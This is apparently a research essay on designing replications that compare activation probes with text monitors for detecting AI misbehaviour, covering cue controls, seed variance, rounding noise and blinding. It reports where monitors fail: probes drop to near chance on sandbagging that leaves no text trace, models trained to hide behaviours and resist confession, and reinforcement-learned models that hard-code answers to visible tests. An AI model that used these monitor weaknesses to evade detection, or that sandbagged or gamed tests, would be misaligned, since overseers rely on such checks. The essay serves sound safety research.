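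The audit is weaker evidence about what the probe measured. The drop to 0.50 shows that the probe depended on the tag, but the tag was also how the model could infer that it was under observation. Removing it would have erased a real belief, so a probe that tracked that belief would have dropped too. Conveying the same information in different words would be a better test, because only a probe that tracks the belief should still work after the change.

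Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how rewording prompts changes evaluation-awareness probes. Each probe was a direction in activation space, the difference between the average activations under prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, with identical task text inside every pair. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, while directions built from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. A replication with new tasks and the old wording would therefore have shown almost perfect agreement.

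The wording also changed the conclusions. Noël tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, keeping the evaluation prompt fixed and changing only the prompt it was contrasted with. This moved the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Noël also calculated a reliability coefficient, which would be 1 if the scores ranked the models identically under every wording and every set of tasks. With the usual single wording, it was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These figures concern differences between models, not monitors, but a probe's advantage over a text monitor could depend on wording in the same way, since system prompts explained about 70% of the variance among Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes.

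### What remains when the revealing text is gone

Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026), in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, tested linear probes on behaviours closer to those a safety monitor has to catch: sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In such data, the system prompt or the model's reasoning often reveals the behaviour. When the researchers filtered out the revealing tokens, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

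When researchers evaluate monitors that read a model's output, they routinely filter out text that reveals an instruction to answer wrongly. That text makes the monitor's task easy, and it will be absent if a model starts to underperform without being told to. Filtering the text for only one monitor makes a comparison unfair. Suppose that a probe and a text monitor would both score 0.85 with the revealing text and 0.70 without it. A study that filters the text monitor's input but lets the probe use activations from the full transcript would report a 0.15 advantage for the probe, even though the two monitors are equally good, and new seeds would reproduce that advantage.

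Hollinsworth and colleagues withhold the agent's reasoning and its hidden instruction from their text monitors. In any such comparison, it matters whether the monitored model had the withheld text in its context when the researchers recorded its activations. A probe can fairly benefit from that text, because a deployed probe would have the same benefit whenever an attacker slipped an instruction into the prompt. But the score of a probe that did so would be a poor guide to how well it detects misbehaviour that a model develops by itself.

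Researchers can filter revealing text from a probe's input in two ways. They can run the model on the full transcript and discard the activations at the tokens that reveal the instruction. But the activations at later tokens depend on the earlier ones and may still carry the instruction, so a probe that keeps its score may still be using it. Alternatively, they can delete the text and rerun the model on the rest. This removes the cue completely, but it may also remove the state that the probe should detect, because the model no longer has the instruction it was following. A large drop in the probe's score could therefore mean either that the probe relied on the cue or that the state was gone.

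Boxo, Neelappa and Raval's second test avoids this difficulty. They trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given an unwanted behaviour. These models' outputs never mentioned the behaviour, so there was nothing to delete. The probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on the unfiltered data, and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is practically chance, compared with 0.89. The training may have given the behaviour a different internal form from the one the probes had learned, which would also lower their scores. Larger probes, such as the EFC probe, might succeed where linear ones fail. Still, given these results, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a linear probe detects sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text.

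### New seeds of one training recipe

Another limitation of model organisms as test cases is that how well an interpretability tool works on them depends on how researchers trained them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 model organisms from two language models of about a billion parameters. Each had one of three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. For each quirk, the researchers tuned the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on some models simply because they showed the quirk more often.

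The tools still did much better on some models than on others. An investigating model using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on the directly trained organisms, but only 16.3% of the time on models that had picked up the quirk only from another organism's transcripts. For the cake quirk, the researchers also repeated each training method with the data in two new random orders, and most scores barely changed. Testing three seeds of one recipe would have shown close agreement and missed the much larger effect of the recipe. However, the tools did poorly on the cake quirk to begin with, and scores near the bottom of the scale have little room to vary, so seeds might matter more where a tool works well.

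In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either documents that describe the behaviour or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method, for a total of 56 models. An AI investigator had to identify the behaviour, with or without an extra tool. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, tools that use the model's internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. The investigator worked on each model 16 times with each tool, so a repeat with new random draws would probably give much the same result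 for each training recipe, but the result for one recipe can be wrong for another.

Neither study tested a probe monitor. Their tools help an investigator search for an unknown behaviour, whereas a monitor checks for a known one. A probe's advantage may depend less on the training recipe, but a team cannot find this out by running new seeds of a single recipe.

### How far a count of successful replications can go

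Replications that differ from the original in model, recipe and data are non-exact, meaning that they differ in more than the random sample. Buzbas and Devezer (2026) argue in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* that even a very large number of non-exact replications cannot reliably separate results that replicate from results that do not. Their argument treats the outcome of each replication as yes or no.

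Let φ be the probability of a yes for one particular way of running the experiment, and let μ be the average of φ over all the ways that would count as a fair test. The quantity ρ = Var(φ)/[μ(1 − μ)] measures how much the ways differ. It is 0 if they all have the same success rate, and 1 if each of them either always succeeds or always fails. If *m* replications share one value of φ, the share of successes, as an estimate of μ, has the variance

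Var = μ(1 − μ) [1/*m* + ρ(*m* − 1)/*m*].

As *m* grows, the first term in the brackets vanishes but the second approaches ρ, so the variance never falls below μ(1 − μ)ρ. The *m* replications are equivalent to only *m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.15, fifty replications are equivalent to about six independent ones, and no number of replications is equivalent to more than 6.7. Buzbas and Devezer compare a result that replicates 80% of the time on average with one that replicates 20% of the time. With fifty exact replications, there is a 95% probability that the observed success rate would fall between 70% and 90% for the first and between 10% and 30% for the second. With ρ = 0.15, the ranges widen to 46–100% and 0–54%, and they overlap.

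In a second model, each replication has its own independently drawn φ and yields one verdict. The variance is then μ(1 − μ)/*m* for any ρ. The verdicts cannot show how much the success rate varies or which of the two models is correct.

The conclusion that no number of replications would be enough depends on the first model. Buzbas and Devezer think the second describes real replication projects more faithfully, and under that model the estimate of the average success rate does become precise as replications accumulate. Fifty replications would easily distinguish an average rate of 80% from one of 20%, leaving only the spread unknown. But the first model fits one common probe design well. A team that runs fifty seeds with one recipe and one set of prompts learns φ for that combination very precisely but little about μ.

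The argument also relies on yes-or-no verdicts, which discard most of what a test of a monitor measures. Advantages of one point and twelve points may both count as a yes. A team that reports the advantage in points, with several seeds for each of several recipes, can estimate how much that advantage varies between recipes. Buzbas and Devezer list estimating the size of an effect and its variation across contexts among the things that replication is good for.

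Their main example comes from psychology, where seventeen laboratories repeated an experiment on thoughts of death with different participants, materials and settings. Machine learning researchers can copy weights, prompts and code exactly, so they should be able to replicate an experiment much more closely, but a published description alone will not be enough. Noël found twelve ways to implement one published method, all consistent with its description, and the choice among them explained 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other factor.

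### Controls that a replication can include

Supporters of replication reply to the third view that a replication can include its own checks for text cues, and that it can answer a narrower question than what a probe measures. For example, a claim might be that a named probe catches at least ten points more sabotage than a named text monitor, at a 1% false-positive rate, on new tasks of a stated kind. A replication can confirm or refute this even if the probe relies entirely on text cues. A developer whose agents do that kind of work could act on the result, because an alarm triggered by a text cue is still useful as long as the cue keeps accompanying the misbehaviour.

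*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) is a candidate for such a narrow test. Its probe predicts when an agent is about to leak a protected secret that another agent has requested. The paper does not establish what signal the probe uses. The probe was trained, but the main text monitor's prompt was not tuned, and all six scenarios come from one task template. New seeds could confirm that the probe beats that monitor on that template, but not the stronger claim that it detects the agent giving in, which needs controls.

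Four controls are useful here. They reuse existing transcripts and monitored models, so they cost much less than training new model organisms, and a team can fix them in the protocol before the confirmatory run. There is therefore less reason to require a separate stage of cue checks first, although a quick check on exploratory data may still save the cost of replicating an obvious artefact.

The first control is to remove the revealing text from both monitors' inputs and report the probe's advantage with and without that text. If the probe leads by 20 points on the full text and by 4 on the filtered text, its lead in detection is real, but most of it depends on text that the text-based monitor may have used less well. A lead of 18 points after filtering would be much better evidence for an internal signal.

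Removing text also shortens the transcript, which can itself shift a pooled score. The second control therefore removes a random span of the same length from the same transcripts. If removing the suspected cue lowers the probe's AUROC by 0.25 and removing random text lowers it by 0.04, the cue accounts for about 0.21 of the drop. Averaging over several random spans per transcript gives a steadier estimate than using one, since a single span may contain something important.

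The third control is a bag-of-words baseline, a word-count classifier like the one in Ivanova and colleagues' nine-task comparison. It is most informative on items whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes such a test for probes on Llama 3.1 8B that classify which capabilities a request calls for along three dimensions. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes got all three dimensions right 60.45% of the time, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for the bag of words and two stronger text classifiers. Those probes evidently use more than vocabulary, although a capable language model might also classify the requests correctly from the text. Similarly, in the single-author audit, a probe for refusals reached an AUROC of 0.97 on harmful and harmless prompts that shared the same trigger words, while simple text statistics reached 0.59.

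For the fourth control, researchers shuffle the labels of the training transcripts, refit the probe and score it against the true test labels. Over many shuffles, the AUROC should average about 0.5. If it does not, the labels are probably leaking into the procedure. The spread of the shuffled scores also matters, because when format separates the test classes sharply, a meaningless direction can line up with the format by luck and score well. Noël found that directions with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. If 29 of 999 shuffled probes do at least as well as the real one, the *p*-value is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.03. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) combines a baseline of this type with eight changes of writing style. The deception probes it tests exceed 0.96 AUROC on clean benchmarks but are fragile on shifted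 data. Combining the two tests is sensible because a probe that relies on a cue can pass the shuffling test, since shuffling breaks the label's link to the cue as well as its link to the misbehaviour.

These controls can also fail if the cue and the misbehaviour coincide in every example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this problem in probes for truth. If a model answers every yes-or-no question in the training data truthfully, its answer always matches the true answer, and a probe could be tracking either. When the model lies, the two are opposites, so a probe that identifies the model's answer 90% of the time is right about the truth only 10% of the time. Fixing this requires changing the data. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist, and varying which symbol stands for which answer.

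Hollinsworth and colleagues built test data with a similar aim. They asked the model each multiple-choice question ten times, kept the question only if all ten answers agreed, then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer. They also removed questions where the response mentioned the answer key. In another test, they used transcripts of Qwen3.5-397B on politically censored topics, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had scored for deception, and kept only the clearest cases. A text monitor with the same knowledge as Haiku could probably recover many of those labels, so the multiple-choice test isolates the model's belief better. Even in that test, a monitor that knows the subject could notice when an answer is wrong. To rule this out, researchers would need to include among the good examples some wrong answers that the model believes are right.

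## Which randomness the seeds must cover

A replication can include all four of these controls and still vary the wrong source of randomness. "Fifteen seeds" might mean fifteen newly trained models, or fifteen fits of one probe to the same transcripts from one model. The fifteen fits show how much the fitting varies, but not how much the result depends on that particular model and its transcripts. At least five random processes can change a probe's measured advantage, and each needs its own kind of repetition.

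| Source of variation | How to draw it again |
|---|---|
| Training of the monitored model | Train the model again from a new seed |
| Sampling of transcripts | Run the agents again on the same tasks |
| Fitting of the probe | Change the data split, starting weights and training order |
| Rounding in the computation | Run the model at another batch size or numerical precision |
| The text monitor's own sampling | Send it the same requests again |

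No seed redraws the researchers' own choices, such as the wording of the probe's training prompts.

### Why a new starting point barely changes a logistic regression

The probe's starting weights are the cheapest thing to reseed, and for a regularised logistic regression they make almost no difference. Regularised means that the fit minimises the average log-loss plus a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖*w*‖². Moving the weights in some direction *v* changes the slope of this function at the rate

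average of *p*(1 − *p*)(*v*·*x*)² + λ‖*v*‖²,

where *p* is the probe's output for a transcript with activation *x*. The average cannot be negative and the penalty term is positive, so the function curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. It has exactly one lowest point, and every starting point leads there.

For example, a probe might have a single weight and two training transcripts, a bad one with activation +1 and a good one with activation −1. With λ = 0.1, the training loss is log(1 + e^(−*w*)) + 0.05*w*², and its slope is zero only at *w* ≈ 1.63. Fits that start at −5 and +5 both end at that value. Fifteen initialisations therefore produce the same probe fifteen times, apart from tiny differences in where the solver stops. The standard deviation across them will be close to zero however fragile the result is. To vary such a probe, researchers have to change its training data, for example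 by drawing a new split.

Without the penalty, the loss in the same example keeps falling as *w* grows and never reaches a minimum, so the result depends on where the fit starts and when it stops. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes without a penalty for 50 passes over the data. One probe had to separate moral from immoral sentences that differ in a mild word, such as lying to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him. It had only 160 pairs of training sentences and about two thousand weights per layer, so many different sets of weights could separate the training data perfectly. Averaged over four seeds, this distinction first became detectable at step 5,000 of the language model's training, but with single seeds the step ranged from 4,000 to 7,000. Grammatical errors became detectable at step 6,000, so a study with one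 seed could have reported the two in the opposite order.

Neural-network probes can have many local optima even with a penalty, so their starting weights matter. The EFC probe in *Telling FIBS* is a neural network, as is the detector in *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which is a recurrent network that reads a response's activations one token at a time to detect harmful content. Before training the detector, Garg and colleagues learn a set of 800 recurring activation patterns that form part of its input, so a full reseeding would have to repeat both stages. In one of their six test settings, the detector and an earlier one called Kelp have F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.734 and 0.735 during generation. Ranking two detectors on a gap that small would require several seeds of each.

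### How much probes have varied between seeds

In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) report some of the best evidence that probes are stable. Their regularised logistic regression detects when a model is secretly encoding sensitive data, for example as a hexadecimal string or in the first letters of successive lines. They trained it on eight kinds of encoding and tested it on a ninth, repeated this with each of the nine kinds held out in turn, and averaged the AUROCs.

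| Seed | AUROC on Mistral-7B | AUROC on Qwen-7B | AUROC on Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.9805 | 0.9980 | 0.9996 |
| 123 | 0.9785 | 0.9971 | 0.9997 |
| 456 | 0.9675 | 0.9958 | 0.9997 |

Revankar and colleagues report a standard deviation of at most 0.006 for every model. For Mistral-7B, this figure comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by three. Dividing by two, as is usual when estimating from a sample of three, gives 0.007. The fitted directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Because this kind of probe has a single optimum, the remaining differences probably come from the data each seed selected.

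Two of the three models score so close to 1 that their scores have almost no room to vary. Mistral-7B scores lower and varies more, from 0.9675 to 0.9805. That variation doesn't affect the conclusion in *MIRAGE*, where the best trained text classifier scored 0.761 on Mistral-7B. But it would obscure a lead as small as the EFC probe's 0.004 AUROC advantage over Claude Haiku on one of the agents in *Telling FIBS*. The text classifier in *MIRAGE* is also a neural network, so a fair estimate of the probe's advantage would need new seeds for both.

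The choice of test items changed the results in *MIRAGE* more than the seed did. On 126 realistic agent scenarios, a monitor that combines two readings of the activations had an AUROC of 0.918, with a 95% interval from 0.857 to 0.957. When the researchers split the scenarios into halves 50 times, the AUROC on the test half had a standard deviation of 0.029, about four times the standard deviation across seeds for Mistral-7B.

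Probes can vary much more when the test material differs from the training material. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied small neural-network probes that predict whether a model's answer is reliable. They measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if the probe ranks the answers perfectly by quality and 0 if it ranks them at random. They reported their main results from one seed and then repeated some of them with five.

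| Probe and test data | Training data | Reported seed | Mean of five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, one dataset | Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Middle layer, one dataset | Different task | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Middle layer, average of three datasets | Same dataset | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Middle layer, average of three datasets | Different task | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
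| Top layer, one dataset | Same dataset | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Top layer, one dataset | Different task | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.18 |

Stacey and colleagues conclude that their single-seed results are reliable. Their five-seed averages also show probes losing most of their accuracy on a different task, but individual numbers are less reliable. On the different task, the top-layer probe does much worse than chance with the reported seed but averages chance accuracy over five seeds.

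The spread is probably larger because the training data determine how a probe treats similar text but not how it treats unfamiliar activations, which can therefore vary with the seed. If so, the spread on a different task is the relevant one for safety monitors, because researchers often train them on one kind of text and use them on another. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, trained their probes mostly on conversations and tested them on agents. The prediction-rejection ratio and AUROC have different scales, so the 0.10 and 0.05 do not carry over from one to the other.

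Random controls need several seeds too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) searched for the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated pattern. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. After seeing token A followed by token B, a model with this skill should predict B the next time A appears. Disabling the responsible heads should destroy the skill, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers should not. In the language model Pythia 1B, disabling one random draw of heads unexpectedly raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more draws gave an average accuracy of 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%, so the reported draw was the highest of nine.

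This looks like bad luck, since Xu had used the same seed for the other models, and on OLMo 1B its result fell in the middle of the distribution. But it shows how misleading a single random control can be. In a comparison of monitors, the control that deletes a random span of text could mislead in the same way.

### Rounding errors and changed text

Even with every seed fixed, a model's activations can change slightly between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total, and that order can depend on how many texts the hardware processes together (the batch size). Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews by sentiment or text messages as spam, then applied them at other batch sizes and in other number formats,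 one with 32 bits and two with 16. The table compares each probe's verdicts on the same example in two runs. "Diverged" examples are those where the model generated different tokens in the two runs.

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts that changed, all examples | Same tokens | Diverged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
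| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

Rounding almost never changed the probe's verdict when the text stayed the same. But in one of the 16-bit formats, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of examples, and by token 20 the two runs had different tokens in 25% of examples. When the text differed, the probe's verdict changed in about one case in eight. Verdicts changed in both directions about equally often, so AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points.

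In a replication, rounding noise will rarely matter if both monitors score saved transcripts. If the agents write new transcripts, rounding can change the course of an episode, adding to the variation among sampled transcripts. In the 32-bit format, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts, so a team that needs exact repetition can use that format, though it takes more compute.

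These are easy tasks with clear boundaries between the classes. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they work at low false-positive rates on harder material. Khatri also refit the whole series of probes from the stored activations with the same seed and reproduced every accuracy exactly, but did not measure how much a different seed would change a probe.

### The text monitor's own noise

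Noise in the text-based monitor also affects a probe's measured advantage over it. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested how consistently a language model judge answers when a company hosts it for many customers at once. They sent 100 requests, each asking for a ranking of ten items, then repeated them exactly the next day. The rankings agreed in 78 cases, below the 99% agreement required by the protocol they had fixed in advance.

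In a follow-up, rankings agreed about as often when the researchers repeated the requests on another day (80.0%) as on the same day (80.5%). Median agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across four providers. Running the model on a private server, with software designed to give the same result at any batch size, helped only while the server was quiet. Other requests arriving at the same time raised disagreement 8.4-fold.

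A text monitor's alarms would probably change less often than these figures suggest. A ranking of ten items counts as different if any two swap places, whereas a suspicion score can change from 62 to 65 without crossing a threshold. Zhu and Zhang also describe their tasks as close to a worst case, because many of the items were almost equally good.

This kind of noise partly averages out over a large test. Suppose 40 of 200 bad steps are borderline, meaning the text monitor flags each of them half the time, and its verdict on the other 160 never changes. On average, 20 verdicts will differ between two runs. The number of borderline steps it catches has a variance of 40 × 0.25 = 10, so recall has a standard deviation of √10/200, or 1.6 percentage points. With ten times as many steps and the same proportion of borderline ones, this falls to 0.5 points.

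Averaging does not help when the noise affects a cut-off applied to the whole test. In *Telling FIBS*, Nemotron's self-monitor only just missed having a usable threshold at 1% false positives, and it might have had one in another run of the same requests. Averaging within one run also does not help if the provider replaces the model without changing its name, because that shifts all the scores together. Sending every request several times, on different days, gives an estimate of the ordinary noise and some chance of noticing a shift.

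### Training the monitored model again

The monitored model's own training is the source of variation that takes the most compute to redraw, and it can have by far the largest effect. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to solve short programming problems. The model earned its reward by passing one visible test, and an output counted as a hack if it passed that test but failed at least one of two hidden tests. Training also penalised the model using one of three monitors, with three seeds for each. A new seed changed the starting weights of the small set of parameters being trained and the sampling of outputs during training, but not the problems, their order or the length of training.

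| Monitor used in training | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL (penalises early commitment to an answer) | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| Cut (a cheaper version of SCL) | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| Activation probe | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.1% |

The table gives the share of hacks among 128 final outputs. With 128 outputs, a rate of 15.6% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the choice of outputs cannot explain a jump to 93.8%. With SCL or Cut, the same recipe produced either a model that hacks occasionally or one that hacks almost every time. Three seeds show that both outcomes occur but are too few to show how often. As Zhou and Tao point out, even if an outcome occurred in all three runs of one version and none of the three runs of another, the *p*-value would still be 0.1.

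The seed number may not fully determine the outcome. The researchers discarded the first run of Cut with seed 0 because it collapsed into outputs that never passed the visible test, so the result for that seed comes from a second run. Unless something else changed between the two runs, they differed because of randomness that the seed doesn't control. This case also shows why a protocol should specify in advance which runs a team may discard.

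The seed affected the kind of hack as well as its frequency. In the SCL run with seed 1, 119 of 120 hacks hard-coded the answer to the visible test. With seed 2, only 27 of 113 did. A monitor good at spotting hard-coded answers would therefore face an easier test on the first model than on the second. The study did not compare a probe with a text monitor on these models, so it does not show how much one's advantage over the other varies between training runs. That variation could be much smaller than the variation in hacking rates. Reinforcement learning may also be especially sensitive to the seed, because a model has to find an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. When Szablewski and colleagues trained model organisms on fixed data in new random orders, most of their tools' scores barely changed.

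New training seeds can change a model's internals even when its behaviour stays the same. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter language model from six seeds. All six models learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text, but they used different sets of attention heads. In one model, disabling four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while disabling the four heads picked out in a second model left it at 84%. A probe reads the combined output of many heads, which may differ less between models than the heads themselves. Still, a team that trains new models should fit a new probe to each one, because applying the old probe would test a different claim, that the probe transfers between models.

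A developer who wants to know whether a probe outperforms a text monitor on the one model it is about to deploy can keep that model fixed and redraw only the transcripts, the probe and the text monitor. The results in *Telling FIBS* are also most naturally read as applying to fixed models, since the researchers gave hidden instructions to existing models and trained no agents. But a claim about a method, such as "probes detect reward hacking better than text monitors do", covers models that nobody has trained yet, so a test of it on a single training run has a sample size of one.

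Computing time is the main reason researchers rarely do this. Zhou and Tao needed about 20 hours of processor time on an A100, a data-centre chip, for each run, even though their model was small and had few trainable parameters. Reblitz-Richardson did all of the main probing experiments in about six hours on a laptop.

### How the sources add up

A simple model shows how to divide the effort. Suppose a team trains *S* models, fits *P* probes to each, and tests all of them on the same *N* items. The advantage measured for one model, one probe and one item is the true average plus three deviations, one due to the model, one to the probe and one to the item. If these deviations are independent, with standard deviations σ_M, σ_P and σ_I, the mean advantage has the variance

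Var = σ_M²/*S* + σ_P²/(*SP*) + σ_I²/*N*.

Each term shrinks only with more independent draws from its own source of randomness. There are *S* draws of the model, *SP* of the probe and *N* of the items. Fitting more probes to the same model therefore doesn't reduce the first term. Adding models or probes doesn't reduce the third, because an item that happens to favour the probe does so in every run.

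In an illustrative case, σ_M = 0.04, σ_P = 0.01 and the item term is 0.0001 (1,000 items with σ_I² = 0.1). The standard error is the square root of the sum of the three terms.

| Design | Model term | Probe term | Item term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 15 probes | 0.001600 | 0.000007 | 0.000100 | 0.041 |
| 5 models, 3 probes each | 0.000320 | 0.000007 | 0.000100 | 0.021 |
| 5 models, 1 probe each | 0.000320 | 0.000020 | 0.000100 | 0.021 |
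| 15 models, 1 probe each | 0.000107 | 0.000007 | 0.000100 | 0.015 |

Spreading fifteen probes over five models halves the standard error compared with fitting all of them to one. With five models, fitting three probes to each instead of one barely reduces the standard error. The extra probes would help more if they varied as much as Stacey and colleagues' probes did on a different task. If σ_P were 0.10, five models would give a standard error of 0.049 with one probe each and 0.033 with three.

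In the design with one model, a team could not tell from the data that the standard error is large, which is a worse problem than its size. The fifteen results share a model and a set of items, so they would scatter by only about 0.01. A team that divided this by √15 would report a standard error of 0.0026, a sixteenth of the true value.

Pooling the items from all seeds leads to the same mistake. Testing five models with three probes each on 1,000 items produces 15,000 paired comparisons, but they are not independent because they reuse the same five models and 1,000 items. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of √(0.1017/15,000), where 0.1017 is the sum of the three variances, or again about 0.0026. The true standard error is 0.021, eight times as large. A measured advantage of 0.01 would therefore seem to be almost four standard errors above zero when it is only half of one.

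The three SCL runs are a real example of how much treating outputs as independent can understate the standard error. The runs contain 384 outputs in total, of which 66% are hacks, and the standard error would be 2.4 points if the outputs were independent. But the hack rates of the three runs are 15.6%, 93.8% and 88.3%. These have a standard deviation of 44 points, so the standard error of their mean is 25 points, about ten times as large. Zhou and Tao avoid the mistake by treating the run as the unit of analysis and reporting the median and range of the three runs.

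Averaging within each model and then calculating the standard error from the *S* averages fixes most of the problem. This method still leaves out the item term when all the models share the same items, because an error common to every average does not affect the spread between them. In the example with five models and three probes each, the standard error would be about 0.018 instead of 0.021. A bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, can include both the model and item terms if it resamples whole models as well as items. It is also better for AUROC, which depends on pairs of items rather than a simple average over them.

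In tests with agents, each new model writes its own transcripts, so models share the tasks but not the texts, and *N* in the formula is the number of tasks. Steps within an episode are also correlated. If an episode has 15 steps whose scores have a correlation of 0.3, they carry as much information as 15/(1 + 14 × 0.3), or about three, independent steps. The tens of thousands of steps in BashArena come from 628 tasks, and the support for a claim about new tasks depends mainly on the number of tasks.

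## What blinding adds to a protocol fixed in advance

A team can record its chosen seeds, tasks and metric in a frozen protocol, a dated plan written before the confirmatory results exist. A sceptic could object that blinding adds nothing to this plan, because a script, not a person, computes the AUROC from a file of scores and a file of labels, and does so in the same way for every monitor.

That is true of the last step, but people make many decisions before it. They label transcripts in which it is unclear whether the agent misbehaved, and decide whether a run that crashed and restarted still counts. They fix bugs, adjust the text monitor's prompt, and judge when enough runs have finished. A protocol can settle some of these decisions in advance, but new transcripts and crashes usually raise questions nobody foresaw.

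### How an interim result tilts a decision

Suppose a team plans ten training runs and has agreed that the probe must beat the text-based monitor by at least 3 points of recall on average. After five runs, the probe's advantages are +9, +2, +3, −8 and +1 points, with a mean of +1.4. Someone reads the log of the −8 run because the result looks odd, and finds that the machine restarted halfway through. Excluding that run raises the mean to +3.75. The +9 run had also restarted, but nobody read its log because the team was happy with the result. Excluding both runs would give a mean of +2.0. The team could defend either keeping or dropping all restarted runs, but the probe meets the 3-point threshold only if they drop the −8 run and keep the +9 run.

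With the mean at +3.75, the team may also stop after five runs, even though it would have continued to ten if the mean had been lower. This raises the rate of false successes even if nobody excludes anything. If the probe has no true advantage, and the measured advantage varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, the mean of ten runs will exceed 3 points about 6% of the time. If the team also checks the mean after five runs and stops if it is above 3, it will report a success about 15% of the time.

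Bugs are harder to cover with a rule, because nobody can list them in advance. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether a language model that compresses notes keeps caveats such as "unconfirmed" more often when they are in labelled fields than in brackets. The model judging the compressed notes tended to return malformed output when a note kept two caveats, and Kwon's program counted that output as a lost caveat. This happened more often in the bracketed condition, so the bug raised the apparent benefit of labelled fields from 4.0 to 9.3 points. Kwon found the bug even though it favoured the hypothesis. Many researchers would look harder for a bug after a disappointing result than after a welcome one, which Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) discuss as biased debugging in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*.

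Knowing only one monitor's result can also bias a comparison. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026), a study of models that complete computer-aided design programs, froze its plan for testing the difference between two systems after one of them had already been scored. The difference was still unknown, but the paper acknowledges that the blinding was asymmetric. A team that sees the probe's test recall before finishing the text monitor's prompt is in a worse position, because it knows the score to beat and can stop improving the prompt too early.

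### Labellers who do not see the scores

Condition blinding keeps a person from knowing which monitor or experimental condition an item belongs to. A program blinds labellers by exporting the transcripts without the monitors' scores or the names of runs and conditions, giving each transcript a random key and shuffling the order. The labellers then apply a written rubric. The program matches the keys to the scores only after every label is in.

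Suppose a test has 100 clearly bad steps and 20 ambiguous ones. Each monitor catches 60 of the clearly bad steps. The probe also flags ten of the ambiguous steps, and the text monitor flags the other ten. A labeller who sees the probe's scores may tend to call the probe's ten bad and the rest good. If so, recall is 70/110 for the probe and 60/110 for the text monitor, a gap of about 9 points, and the text monitor's ten flags on ambiguous steps count as false alarms. If a labeller who can't see the scores calls five steps from each group bad, both monitors have a recall of 65/110.

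*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, used GPT-5.6 Sol to check its manual labels in this way. The researchers gave the model each of 900 texts alone in a fresh session, and each of the 450 pairs of those texts twice, with the order reversed. They withheld the probe scores, their own labels and the paper's claims. In *Telling FIBS*, Claude Haiku 5.5 both labelled the steps and served as a text monitor. A model used for both may make the same mistakes in each role, even if it never sees its scores as a monitor. A replication should therefore also use different models for labelling and monitoring.

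Labellers should not know the condition either, because they may make more mistakes in one condition than in another. *The Agent Knew* (2026) studies whether interventions on an agent change how honestly it reports its unauthorised actions, so an uneven error rate could look like an effect of the intervention. To check for this, an annotator relabelled 235 reports, seeing the task and the action log but not the model's name, the condition or the earlier label.

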